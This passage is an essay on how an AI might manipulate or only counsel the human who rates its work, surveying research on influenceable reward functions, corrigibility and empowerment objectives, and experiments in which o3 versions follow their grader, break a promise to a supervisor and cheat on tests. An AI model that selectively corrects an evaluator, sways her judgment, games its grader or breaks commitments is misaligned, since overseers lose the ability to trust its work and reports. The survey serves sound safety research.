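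One reply is that aiming at Dana's understanding differs from aiming at her approval. Carroll and colleagues' example of an AI tutor that chooses the order of mathematics exercises supports this. The tutor has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. Students can also ask for this influence. So an AI can try to change someone's mind without tampering with it.

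An AI that aims to improve an evaluator's understanding behaves differently from one that aims to win her approval when correcting a mistake would lower the score. Suppose Dana has misunderstood ten things about a proposal. Five of the mistakes make it look worse than it is, by 0.4 points each, and the other five make it look better by the same amount. An AI that aims to improve her understanding corrects all ten, and her score doesn't change. An AI that aims to win her approval corrects only the five that make the proposal look worse, and gains 2 points. Everything the second AI tells her is true, and she understands the proposal better than before. Researchers could test for this by planting both kinds of misunderstanding in reviewers and recording which ones the AI corrects.

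The distinction between aiming for Dana's understanding and aiming for her approval is less clear when the AI is convinced that its proposal is good. It still aims for her to understand, but it may take her rejection as proof that she hasn't, and keep explaining until she agrees.

To prevent this, an independent examiner could decide when Dana has understood enough. The examiner could ask her to state the strongest objection to the proposal, or to predict what would happen if the study had half as many participants. Once she passed, the AI would have to stop explaining, whichever way she was leaning. But no examiner could grade her judgment of whether the study's risks to volunteers are acceptable. The AI could also influence that judgment by choosing what to explain, so Dana or the examiner would need a say in what it covers.

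Asking the AI about its aims wouldn't settle the matter, because it might mistake its own manipulation for counsel. Byrnes observes that people who become good at changing what others want usually make the same flattering mistake, which is why the famous self-help book *How to Win Friends and Influence People* has "influence" in its title rather than "manipulate".

### Can a machine manipulate without intending to?

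Some philosophers doubt that a machine can have the relevant kind of aims. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) describes the view that people who complain that an algorithm manipulates them are speaking loosely, and that the real manipulators are the people who designed it to affect us. This view fits a company that deliberately builds a compulsive app, but it doesn't fit the AI that times Dana's coffee if its developers only wanted good proposals and never thought about coffee.

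Other philosophers would slightly adjust existing theories of manipulation to cover machines, or change the concept itself. Still others think it hardly matters whether machines literally manipulate us, as long as calling them manipulative helps us understand our dealings with them.

Carroll and colleagues focus on influence that designers didn't intend, and analyse it by incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence Dana if doing so raises its reward in training. It has intent, in their sense, if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the influence serves some objective. Intent in this sense doesn't require consciousness, and they insist that attributing it to a system doesn't excuse the designers. An influence is covert to the extent that Dana is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Under one definition of harm they discuss,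 an action is harmful if she would have been better off without it.

The AI that times its reports has an incentive to do so, since coffee raises its scores. Its influence is covert if Dana sees the cup but doesn't know about the timing. It does her little harm, because she enjoys the coffee and the damage is to the research. Intent is the hardest to establish. On one definition that Carroll and colleagues cite, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited from it. This AI could meet all of these conditions, but to confirm that it foresaw the result, researchers would have to know what it predicted, and they can't easily read that from inside a language model.

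Carroll and colleagues see problems with defining manipulation either with or without intent. A definition that requires intent can't be applied reliably, because researchers haven't agreed how to measure intent. Without that requirement, the definition covers a system that happens to do something covert and harmful once, while trying random actions during training. Incentives are also an unreliable test, because a system may never learn to act on an incentive, and a language model may manipulate people only because it imitates manipulative characters in the novels it was trained on.

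Why an influence persists matters more to Dana's developers than whether the machine intended it. Language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong. Carroll and colleagues mention that this may be because authoritative language leads human raters to approve mistaken answers. A model wouldn't need to plan this. Training would reinforce the confident tone because it won approval, much as it could reinforce serving coffee at the right moment.

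Developers can look for this without deciding whether the model has intentions. Carroll and colleagues describe a proposal to identify agents as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently. A model that plans might adapt as soon as it learned that a confident tone now lowered its scores. A model with a trained habit would change only after more training, so a test has to include training. Developers could train one copy of the model with raters who are easily impressed by confidence and another with raters who check every answer. If only the first copy sounds confident when it is wrong, it learned the tone because raters rewarded it.

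## Can the line be written into an AI's objective?

Developers usually train an AI to maximise a score. The most direct way to protect Dana would be a scoring formula under which teaching her can raise the score but tampering with her never does. But the formula has to score the AI's work by some standard, and if that standard is Dana's, the AI may be able to change it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. The assistant has to decide which request to follow. If its training rewards her future satisfaction, it may also learn to soothe her worries about her health, because she is easier to satisfy when she isn't worried.

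### A model of an evaluator who changes

Researchers often model an AI's decisions as a Markov decision process. The model consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the AI, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a fixed reward for each step. Carroll and colleagues let the reward depend on the person's cognitive state, written θ (theta), which includes anything that affects how she evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

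- *S*, the possible states of the world, such as which reports the AI has submitted;
- Θ, the cognitive states Dana could be in;
- *A*, the AI's possible actions;
- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), the probability that action *a* takes the world from *s* to *s*′ and Dana from θ to θ′;
- *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′), the score Dana would give that step if she were in state θ.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. If one policy is best by every standard Dana could come to have, the AI can follow it. If no such policy exists, the situation is what Carroll and colleagues call normatively ambiguous, and someone has to decide which standard counts.

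Suppose the AI will submit ten reports of equal quality to Dana. Before the first one, it can leave her alone, give her a short statistics course, or give her a long-lasting mood drug. The reports use a sound method that she doesn't know, so she would score them higher after the course. She doesn't think she needs a course, and she would hate to be drugged. The drug would make her love both the reports and the drug, and find lessons tedious. The scores below are invented.

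| What Dana scores | Present standard | Standard after the drug | Standard after the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being left alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Getting the course | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| Getting the drug | −10 | 10 | −10 |
| Each report | 5 | 10 | 8 |

The AI's best plan depends on whose scores it adds up.

| Plan | Approval as she gives it | By her initial standard | By her final standard |
|---|---|---|---|
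| Leave her alone | 0 + 50 = 50 | 0 + 50 = 50 | 0 + 50 = 50 |
| Course | −1 + 80 = 79 | −1 + 50 = 49 | 2 + 80 = 82 |
| Drug | −10 + 100 = 90 | −10 + 50 = 40 | 10 + 100 = 110 |

An AI that maximises Dana's approval as she gives it will drug her. She scores the drug at −10 while she is still sober, but her ten delighted reports afterwards more than make up for that. If there were only four reports, the AI would teach her instead, because the course would earn 31 and the drug 30. With five reports, the drug would win by 40 to 39. Having more reports favours the drug without making it any more legitimate.

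Carroll and colleagues consider a person who has two possible standards and can't go back once she has changed. They prove that if the AI can earn a higher average reward after changing her than it ever could if she stayed the same, changing her becomes the best plan once the AI plans far enough ahead. They think recommender systems that maximise total engagement have a similar incentive, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

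An AI that follows Dana's final standard would drug her even for a single report, because the drugged Dana approves of having been drugged. Carroll and colleagues compare this rule to the usual way of training language models on human feedback. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so their ratings reflect any effect the answer had on them.

An AI that uses her initial standard leaves her alone. It rejects both the drug and the course, though the course scores only one point below leaving her alone. If she scored the course at 1 instead of −1, the AI would teach her. Like an approval-directed agent, it relies on what she thinks of the course today.

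This rule also preserves whatever state the AI first finds Dana in. If someone had drugged her before the AI met her, her initial standard would give 110 to another dose and 100 to leaving her alone, so the AI would keep her drugged. The rule can also lead the AI to push people into changes they will dislike. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that follows his initial standard encourages him to become one, and it keeps encouraging him after he comes to dislike the life because it still uses that initial standard.

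### Acting only where every standard agrees

Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious rule. The AI may follow a plan only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person could come to have. If several plans pass, the AI chooses one that it can't improve by any standard without making it worse by another.

The ten reports get the same total under any single standard, whichever plan the AI follows, so only the score for the influence itself matters. The drug fails because Dana gives it −10 both by her present standard and by the one she would have after the course. The course fails because she gives it −1 now and would give it −3 if drugged. Even if her present standard favored the course, the standard she would have if drugged would still rule it out, although the AI never drugs her.

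Carroll and colleagues accept that their rule often permits only inaction. They suggest that if no action would be an improvement by every standard, developers may need to ask whether to build the system at all.

They compare eight rules in total. The other four give these results for Dana:

| Rule | What the AI does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score each step by the standard she would have had without the AI | Leaves her alone | Gives up on helping her standards improve faster than they would have anyway |
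| Maximise approval as she gives it, using only plans that don't change how her standards develop | Leaves her alone | Forbids the course, however useful it is |
| Maximise her score for the next step only | Leaves her alone | Allows influence that pays off immediately |
| Score everything by one standard that the developers choose | Depends on the standard | Someone has to choose the standard |

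Looking only one step ahead protects Dana here because the drug's benefits come later, but it gives the wrong answer when the costs are what come later. Clickbait gets a click now and loses the user's trust over time, so a recommender that looks only one step ahead chooses it, while one that plans further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason.

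Over ten reports, only the last of the eight rules can lead the AI to choose the course. If the developers choose the standard Dana would have after the course, the course earns 82, leaving her alone earns 80, and the drug earns 70. But if they choose the standard she would have on the drug, the course earns 97, leaving her alone earns 100, and the drug earns 110, so the AI drugs her. The rule works only if the developers already know that the course improves her standard and the drug doesn't.

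### Measuring change from a baseline

Developers could limit how much the AI changes Dana from how she would otherwise have been, instead of choosing the right standard. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes discusses one such stopgap, which the AI researcher Max Harms proposed in 2024. Harms compares the values a person would have under the AI's plan with the values she would have if the AI did nothing. The plan's score is the power it gives her multiplied by the similarity of the two sets of values, which runs from 0 to 1.

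Suppose a plan to explain the reports clearly gets 10 for empowerment and leaves Dana's values unchanged, so its score is 10. Adding the course raises empowerment to 12 but lowers similarity to 0.6, for a score of 7.2, so the AI doesn't teach her. The rule correctly discourages a drug that changes her values without giving her more power, but it discourages the course for the same reason. Harms saw this problem from the start and noted that the rule would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy.

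Byrnes objected that plain facts can also change what people want. Harms replied that the penalty should apply only to changes in what people value for its own sake, and not to changes in their plans. An AI could then tell someone that a shop is closed, even though this changes their plan to go there, but it shouldn't tell them intense stories about pigs suffering that change how much they care about pigs. Byrnes allowed that his objection might be overstated, but he still didn't know how to train the kind of AI he studies to make this distinction.

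Harms's reply would let the AI point out a figure that Dana had misread, because that changes her verdict but not her aims. However, hiding the seven failed pilots in the earlier example wouldn't change anything she values for its own sake either, so the rule would need a separate ban on deception.

The baseline also fails when someone else is trying to influence Dana. Suppose a rival laboratory will brainwash her unless the AI intervenes. The baseline is then a brainwashed Dana, so the rule penalises the AI for protecting her. Harms has suggested comparing her with how she would be if the AI did nothing for only a moment, which makes the baseline roughly what she values now. The AI could then defend her. But the baseline would change whenever her values did, so small changes might add up, as they did with the ten adjustments to her implant.

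Harms has since abandoned the formula because it measures power incorrectly. It subtracts how well things go in an imagined comparison case, which gives the AI a reason to make that case terrible. In practice, that case would usually match the real one, so the AI could raise its score by ruining the world.

A baseline can also allow for some influence. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, give the AI a budget for how far it may move a person's preferences from a baseline, along with a limit on how fast it may do so. The total change must satisfy

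Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *d*(θ<sub>*t*</sub> with the AI's policy, θ<sub>*t*</sub> with the baseline policy) ≤ *B*,

where *d* measures the distance between the preferences expected under the two policies at time *t*, and *B* is the budget.

Suppose we measure distance by how much Dana's score for a report changes. The course raises each score by 3 points, so it uses 30 points of the budget over ten reports. The drug uses 50, so a budget of 40 allows the course and forbids the drug. But half a dose that raised each score by 2.5 points would use only 25, so any budget large enough for the course would also allow the half dose.

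Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the baseline could be a human tutor instead of inaction. If a tutor would have taught Dana the same course, the AI's course uses none of the budget, while leaving her alone uses 30 points. Half a dose of the drug uses only 5, because it brings her scores to 7.5, close to the 8 she would give after the course. We could improve the measure by checking how well she tells good reports from bad ones, but then we would be measuring whether she had become a better judge, not only how much she had changed.

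They combine the budget with other limits. One forbids the AI from increasing the expected error in factual beliefs that shape a person's preferences, which should stop it from hiding the failed pilots. This limit covers only facts, not moral disagreements. Another requires that the person not be too dissatisfied when looking back on what happened. That wouldn't stop the AI from drugging Dana, because she would be delighted.

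### What would Dana conclude after ideal reflection?

Byrnes considers a rule that compares Dana with a copy of herself who has unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. Under it, the AI is counselling Dana if it moves her toward the copy's conclusions and manipulating her if it moves her away from them. The course would pass if the copy would eventually work out the same statistics, while a drug that made Dana love bad reports would fail.

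Yet the rule would also allow the AI to stimulate Dana's brain until she approved of a good report. The ideal Dana would approve of it too, and the rule requires only that their verdicts match, however the AI brings that about.

Byrnes has several doubts about the rule himself. A person with infinite time might go mad, or might never reach true beliefs. An AI that aimed for Dana's ideal conclusions might refuse to let the actual Dana correct it. He also doesn't know what training could give an AI such an abstract goal.

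A commenter on Byrnes's post described a related idea from the Alignment Research Center, but warned that they might have misunderstood it. The AI considers the different people someone might become, depending on what the AI does, and takes an action only if those future selves approve of it on the whole. They can all question an honest AI. Suppose an advertisement could persuade anyone who saw it to fill the world with paperclips. Most of a person's possible future selves would never have seen it, and they would be horrified to learn what it led to, so the AI wouldn't show it.

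The three possible Danas give the drug an average score of about −3.3 and the course about −0.7, so the AI would do neither. The proposal lets people ignore future selves who went through a clearly wrong process. If we leave out the drugged Dana, the course averages 0.5 and the drug −10, so the AI teaches her. This is the right result, but we got it by deciding beforehand that being drugged is clearly wrong and taking a course isn't.

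### Removing the motive to change her

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the AI's reason to influence people instead of limiting the size of its influence. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Someone's political beliefs might be an example. The AI ignores any reward that it would gain by changing the delicate part. To do this, it predicts how that part would develop if the AI took some default action, and scores every plan as if the part had developed that way.

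In one illustration of the method, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects the 10 points. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate, the agent plans as if the person will stay on the path. In that plan, pushing earns nothing, so the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent will use the short path.

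Suppose the AI's designers treat Dana's whole standard as delicate and make leaving her alone the default. The AI then scores every report at 5 whatever it does to her, and the plans earn 50, 49 and 40, as they did under her initial standard. It has no reason to drug her, but it also has no reason to teach her.

Suppose the designers treat only Dana's mood as delicate and let the AI benefit from improving her knowledge of statistics. The course then earns 79, leaving her alone earns 50, and the drug earns 40. The AI chooses the course, as we want, because its designers have separated what it may change in Dana from what it may not. But it now also has a reason to choose which facts she learns. It could teach her only about the successful pilots, and her higher scores would still count as coming through her knowledge.

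Removing the motive to change Dana also doesn't stop the AI from exploiting changes that happen anyway, for instance by saving its bad proposals for the evening.

The method can fail even when the AI isn't trying to exploit anything. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users became more interested in whatever they saw. It slowed the drift in users' preferences without making the recommendations noticeably less accurate, but it didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is safe only if side effects on the delicate part are unlikely to be harmful. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability, and they don't know how to prove that it holds.

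Another obstacle they list is that experiments alone can't establish how much reward passes through the delicate part, except for effects over a single step, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. They also call deciding what counts as delicate "a complicated ethical decision".

### Limiting impact and preserving agency

Some researchers have suggested penalising an AI for having a large impact on the world. This would discourage it from changing Dana's goals, since that could affect everything she does afterwards. Byrnes objects that telling people the truth can also have a large impact. If the AI told Dana that a trial was poisoning its volunteers, she might shut down a whole research programme.

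Suppose the course and the drug would change equally many of her decisions, and the AI incurs the same penalty *p* for either. If it maximises approval as she gives it, minus the penalty, the course scores 79 − *p*, the drug scores 90 − *p*, and leaving her alone scores 50. The drug is the best plan when *p* is below 40 and leaving her alone is best when *p* is above 40, so no value of *p* makes the AI choose the course.

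Other proposals would have the AI protect people's power to get what they want. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes that an AI's overriding objective be to empower particular people to guide, correct and control it. Kanwal and Tran would have an AI give more weight to keeping a person's options open when it is less sure what she wants. An AI with such an aim should not disable Dana's "reject" button.

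The AI may still have no reason to avoid changing which button Dana wants to press. Researchers often measure empowerment by how strongly a person's actions can affect what happens next. If "approve" and "reject" each reliably do what they should, Dana has one bit of control over every proposal. The rewired Dana would have the same control, even though she would never want to reject anything.

The AI researcher Jacob Cannell has argued for making human empowerment an AI's main goal, but he accepts that manipulating people might sometimes be the best way to increase their long-term potential. He replied to Byrnes that any approach to alignment will face this trade-off, as parents do with their children. That may be true, but it means the AI can't use a measure of empowerment to decide how to make the trade-off.

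*Corrigibility Transformation* addresses the related problem of how to stop an AI from resisting changes to its goals. It describes a way to convert almost any goal into one that allows such changes. The AI predicts the reward it would get if it could prevent changes at no cost, and at each step tries only to maximise that prediction, so it gains nothing by preventing them. This would help Dana correct the AI's mistakes, but it would help much less if someone had changed her so that she no longer saw them as mistakes.

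### What the formulas need from outside

Suppose every number in Dana's table stays the same, but the drug is replaced by a year of demanding training. Dana dreads the training now, and a short statistics course wouldn't change her mind, but afterwards she would be deeply grateful for it. It would also help her see the merits of reports she now finds mediocre. In this case, many people would think the AI should offer her the training, or at least try to persuade her to take it.

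If two stories have the same scores and probabilities, a formula that uses only those numbers gives the same plan for both. If the right plans differ, the formula is wrong in at least one story. Carroll and colleagues make this point with the example of Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now never wants to see conspiracy theories, but would always want to see them once he believed in them. In other stories with the same mathematical structure, the AI's influence can seem desirable.

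Better information about what people want wouldn't solve this problem. Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI already knows every standard a person could have and how each action would change that person's standards, and still find no rule that works in general. The missing information is what caused the change and whether that kind of cause makes someone a better judge.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about training AI on moral judgments that change over time. Suppose Dana gives a report a 5 in March and an 8 in June. If she has learned something, developers should give more weight to the 8. If her scores fluctuate at random, developers should treat both as noisy measurements and perhaps use the average, 6.5. If the AI drugged her in May, they should discard the 8. All three cases produce the same two scores, so developers need to know why Dana's score changed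 before they can choose a method.

Kanwal and Tran likewise conclude that their framework needs "further normative commitments about which changes should count as improvements". Developers make such commitments when they choose a baseline, label part of a person delicate, or decide which of her future selves to ignore. Even choosing inaction as the baseline is a commitment, because it favours the influences that would have shaped her without the AI. Kanwal and Tran point out that inaction is a poor baseline if she is already on course for addiction or violence.

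A formula can still be useful once people have made that judgment. If designers decide that an AI may improve Dana's knowledge but not profit from her mood, a path-specific objective gives the AI a precise instruction and lets others see and dispute the decision. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic for a similar reason. People usually help each other in acceptable ways without a general theory of which version of a changing person to serve.

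## Would an AI trained on human approval learn where the line is?

People learn what counts as manipulation from examples and complaints, without a formula, and they mostly agree about new cases. Perhaps an AI could learn the same way. Its developers would not then have to decide in advance whether an antidepressant would corrupt Dana's judgment, because the AI would have learned from her past ratings what she approves of.

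An AI trained on human approval would score plans using a learned stand-in for Dana, which is a model of her judgment. Training adjusts the stand-in until its scores match hers on the examples. In the process, the stand-in acquires an approval concept, meaning whatever it counts as approval, including in cases it never saw. The examples constrain that concept only in the cases they cover.

### Three concepts that fit the same ratings

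AI systems often learn a rule that fits their training but fails elsewhere. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. A game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. A program that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital took them.

Dana's ratings could mislead an AI in the same way. It might learn that a plan is good if she says yes after the AI has carried it out, if she endorses it beforehand, or if she would endorse it if nothing had interfered with her mind.

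| Plan | Whatever Dana says yes to | What Dana endorses beforehand | What an unaltered Dana would endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a figure she has misread | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order the coffee she asked for | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Submit a report with an obviously invented figure | No | No | No |
| Give her an antidepressant when she is depressed and refuses it because she thinks nothing will help | Yes | No | Depends on whether depression counts as an alteration |
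| Turn up an implant that already keeps her content | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rewire her | Yes | No | No |

The concepts agree on everyday plans, which are the only kind Dana rates. We can see why more ratings of that kind don't help by comparing how well two concepts predict them:

new odds = old odds × P(ratings | first concept) ÷ P(ratings | second concept).

If both concepts predict every rating equally well, the fraction is 1, and no number of ratings will change the odds.

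Some ratings favour the wrong concept. Suppose Dana approves three reports because they misled her, although she would have objected beforehand to a plan to mislead her. The first concept predicts those approvals, while the second predicts rejections. If the AI assumes that 2% of ratings are random slips, each approval favours the first concept by 0.98 ÷ 0.02 = 49 to 1, and the three together favour it by 49³, or about 118,000 to 1. Neural networks don't do this calculation, but training pushes them in the same direction, because it corrects them whenever their predictions differ from the recorded rating.

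Developers could ask Dana about the rewiring as a hypothetical and train the AI on her refusal. That would count against the first concept, but the AI could keep that concept and add an exception for brain surgery. Suppose her ratings cover the argument, the course, sleep and coffee. All 2⁴ = 16 ways to answer yes or no to the other four influences on her list would fit those ratings. A learner that prefers simple rules will discard most of these, such as accepting the rewiring while refusing psychotherapy. But it won't necessarily choose between the three concepts in the table, which are all fairly simple.

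Before Dana rates anything, a language model has already been trained on a great deal of writing about brainwashing, medicine and consent, which probably gives it some idea of why people would object to the rewiring. How much that helps depends on whether the human idea of manipulation is clear enough to learn, and on whether training for approval leads the AI to act on that idea.

### Byrnes's argument from free will

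Steven Byrnes doubts that people have a coherent idea of manipulation for an AI to learn. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he argues that we rely on false intuitions about free will to distinguish advice from manipulation. He is writing about a hypothetical AI that learns much as a human brain does, not about language models.

His explanation begins with our habit of treating feelings as properties of things. Diapers disgust us, so we think of disgustingness as something in the diaper. When a thing surprises us, we think of the thing itself as unpredictable, and this is part of what makes people and animals seem alive. Sometimes the details of what someone does surprise us but the result doesn't. We can't predict exactly how a man will reach for his mug, but we can predict that he will drink the coffee, so we say he wants it.

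We think about ourselves in a similar way. Each of us seems to contain a self whose wants have no cause. When someone finds a cause for a want, the self seems less free. Byrnes gives the example of ghrelin, a hormone that an empty stomach releases. Knowing about it, he might see himself as partly its puppet when he wants food.

On this view, an act is Dana's own if we can trace it back to her will and no further. If we can trace it through her to the AI's will, the AI has manipulated her. We assign blame in the same way. If someone brainwashes a man into wanting to rob a bank, we hold the brainwasher at least partly responsible, because the robbery seems to begin with what the brainwasher wanted.

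People also tend to call an influence counsel if they like it and manipulation if they don't. Byrnes thinks this fits the intuition about free will, since we treat desires we are happy with as our own and unwelcome ones as urges that interfere with us.

An AI would have difficulty finding the line because every desire has causes. Dana's respect for careful statistics came from her genes, her teachers and the studies she happened to read. An AI that traced those causes would never reach a point where her will began. Byrnes expects that the better an AI can model people, the less sense it will make to the AI to think of them as acting freely or being manipulated. He compares its view of us to our view of a pile of rocks we are trying to balance, since we don't wonder whether we are letting the rocks express themselves.

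Byrnes fears that an advanced AI would plan with its accurate model of people. If the idea of manipulation belonged only to a cruder model that the AI no longer used for planning, the idea wouldn't restrain it. Similarly, the moon seems to follow us as we walk at night, but a NASA engineer who sees it that way can still plan lunar trajectories, because the engineer uses physics and ignores the illusion.

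The AI might also keep the word but apply it only to what others do, and think of its own influence as advice. Byrnes thinks an AI that wanted to follow social norms could still gradually shift them toward its own goal in this way.

Some invented numbers show how such a shift could change an approval concept. Suppose 90% of raters object to a practice, and in each round of training the AI wins over a tenth of those who still object. After six rounds, the share who object is

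0.9 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 48%.

An AI that learned what counts as manipulation from the latest majority of raters would now classify the practice as advice. An AI that planned far enough ahead might notice the shift in raters' views and disapprove of it, since it would know what they thought at the start. Byrnes isn't certain this would go wrong, but he doesn't want to rely on a motive that depends on judgments the AI can change.

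### Does the concept need free will?

Commenters on the post objected that some manipulation is easy to describe without free will. An AI can tell Dana something false, predict the mistaken belief this will give her, and benefit when she acts on it. This description doesn't require her will to be uncaused. In reply to a related objection, Byrnes conceded that a confused everyday concept may overlap with a well-defined one. His argument is therefore stronger against the everyday idea of manipulation than against every possible replacement for it.

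A replacement test might be whether Dana's approval depends on the quality of the proposal. Her approval can depend on quality even if it is entirely the product of earlier causes. Every thermometer reading has causes too, but it indicates the room's temperature only if that temperature caused it, rather than a match under the bulb. An AI with an excellent model of Dana would be well placed to know when her approval depended on quality. This test works for mistakes in a calculation, but there may be nothing comparable to the room's temperature when she decides how much risk to volunteers is acceptable.

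Byrnes considers another replacement, which Abram Demski proposed in 2022. On this account, something is an agent to an observer who can predict what it will achieve better than how it will achieve it. The concept is useful even if a better-informed observer might see only causes, just as temperature is useful mainly to people who can't track every particle. But this account identifies agents without protecting them from manipulation. If an AI brainwashed Dana into wanting paperclips, and she then devised ingenious ways to make them, she would still count as an agent.

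### Wentworth's reply

In a reply to Byrnes's post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth suggested that an AI might need a concept of non-manipulation for its own internal workings. He assumes that a general intelligence solves a hard problem by breaking it into smaller ones and giving them to different parts of itself. One part could often do its job better by taking over another part and making it help, but if the parts kept doing this, the whole system could never finish anything complicated.

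Wentworth concludes that any general intelligence built this way must have something that stops its parts from manipulating each other. He guesses that there is one natural way to do this, which many kinds of mind would arrive at. He admits the argument is frustrating because it suggests that a precise concept exists but does not define it.

Byrnes replied with the example of someone who wants to look nice tonight but whose wool sweater is wet. The hottest dryer setting would dry it in time but shrink it. If a separate part of the mind handled the drying, it might remove the conflict by deleting the goal of looking nice. Byrnes thinks this doesn't happen because the mind has no such separate parts. A person looking at a large painting focuses on one patch at a time but interprets it in the context of the rest. Similarly, a person deciding how to dry the sweater is still partly aware of wanting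 to look nice, and so rejects the hottest setting.

Wentworth thought this missed the more likely failure. The drying task might take up so much attention that the person forgot about looking nice, even though they still had that goal. Byrnes agreed that people get caught up in a subgoal and lose sight of its purpose, but said they usually notice afterwards and learn from it. He concluded that an AI should keep its supervisor's wishes in mind while planning, and learn from any mistake that goes against them. This is close to the approval-directed agent, and it leaves open what the AI takes those wishes to be.

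Another commenter argued that Wentworth's point holds even for a mind without separate parts. Someone who needs to buy food might tie a string around a finger as a reminder, but wouldn't think of vomiting to be hungrier at the shop and buy more. Both plans would influence the person's later self, yet only one seems worth considering, and this difference needs an explanation.

Even if an AI had such a concept, it might not fit Dana. A part of an AI has a task given by the whole, so interference is easy to define as whatever diverts the part from that task. Dana's job as a reviewer is partly like this, because she is supposed to find errors. But she is also still working out what she values, and nobody has assigned her the answer.

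Byrnes makes a similar point about the hope that an AI will learn what manipulation is by protecting itself from it, then apply the idea to humans. An AI that wants paperclips will resist any change to that goal, because the change would mean fewer paperclips. It is already sure of what it wants. If it applied to Dana what it learned from guarding that goal, it would try to keep Dana's values fixed too, and so would have no way to recognise a good education.

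### Could skilful training be enough?

A commenter under one of Demski's posts on wireheading thought developers could manage without a definition, arguing that both the easy and the hard problem rest on a mistaken view of reinforcement learning. In the commenter's view, reward strengthens whatever thinking led to the rewarded action, and an AI doesn't necessarily want the reward itself.

Suppose developers reward an AI for making diamonds before it knows anything about its own training. It may come to care about diamonds. When it later finds out how its rewards work, it has no particular reason to start caring about the rewards instead. On this view, developers should ask which rewards will build the values they want, and when to give them. The commenter was confident that training on human feedback would be enough if developers did it skilfully.

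Demski agreed that such agents don't seek reward by definition. He worried that feedback can't count against an AI that has learned to model the source of the feedback, because an accurate model of the source predicts the feedback at least as well as anything else. When three reports fooled Dana, for example, an AI that had learned what would make her say yes predicted all three ratings correctly, while one that had learned what she would endorse got all three wrong.

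He also thought that developers who haven't worked out what they want to teach an AI will overlook ways the training can go wrong. For example, they might punish the AI for tampering with its own circuits and reward it for leaving them alone, without noticing that they had taught it nothing about tampering with people.

The two also disagreed about timing. The commenter's account depends on the AI forming its values before it understands its training. Demski suspected, with low confidence, that the order of training examples makes little difference to large neural networks. If so, values that formed early would have no special protection from later training.

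### Whom do trained models try to please?

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether training teaches models to follow the grader, the automatic process that scores their work. An AI that tries to satisfy its grader and one that tries to do what its developers intend usually behave identically. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader.

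Researchers generated thousands of fake memos, articles and other documents, and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy learned, for example, that the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leaders prefer double ones. The other copy learned the reverse. If each copy writes code in the style its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader's preference over that of OpenAI's leaders. The documents had to describe both preferences because models that learned about only one authority's preference tended to attribute it to the others too.

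Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. It usually identified whom a model was trained to please, but had trouble with the model meant to please users. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more, though the increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. Their choices between users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional European law changed comparatively little.

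In another experiment, the documents set honesty against finishing a task. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to do its work. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise. In each case, the model had also learned that OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Version of o3 | Documents claim the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents claim the grader rewards honesty |
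|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The documents may also have drawn attention to honesty in general, since both copies of the early version broke the promise less often after reading them. But that can't easily explain why the late version responded so differently to the two sets of documents.

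In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, a late version of the model recalled that OpenAI's leaders treated any broken commitment as a serious failure. After reasoning that its work was usually graded on whether the tests passed, it made the promise and then broke it. Ignorance of what its developers wanted doesn't explain this behaviour.

Training models to cheat on tests increased their shift toward the grader's preference. In a comparison of coding styles, the average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

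The grader in these experiments was a program, and the tests did not measure whether a model would tamper with a person. The results support Demski's worry that training can favour whatever predicts the score over what developers intend, but they don't refute the commenter, because nobody designed this training run to give o3 good values.

### What models learn from people they can influence

The older experiments by Williams and colleagues come closer to Dana's case, because the simulated users could be influenced. The model they trained on users' ratings learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds, even though it had already been through safety training. Their attempts to prevent this show how hard it is to teach the right concept with examples.

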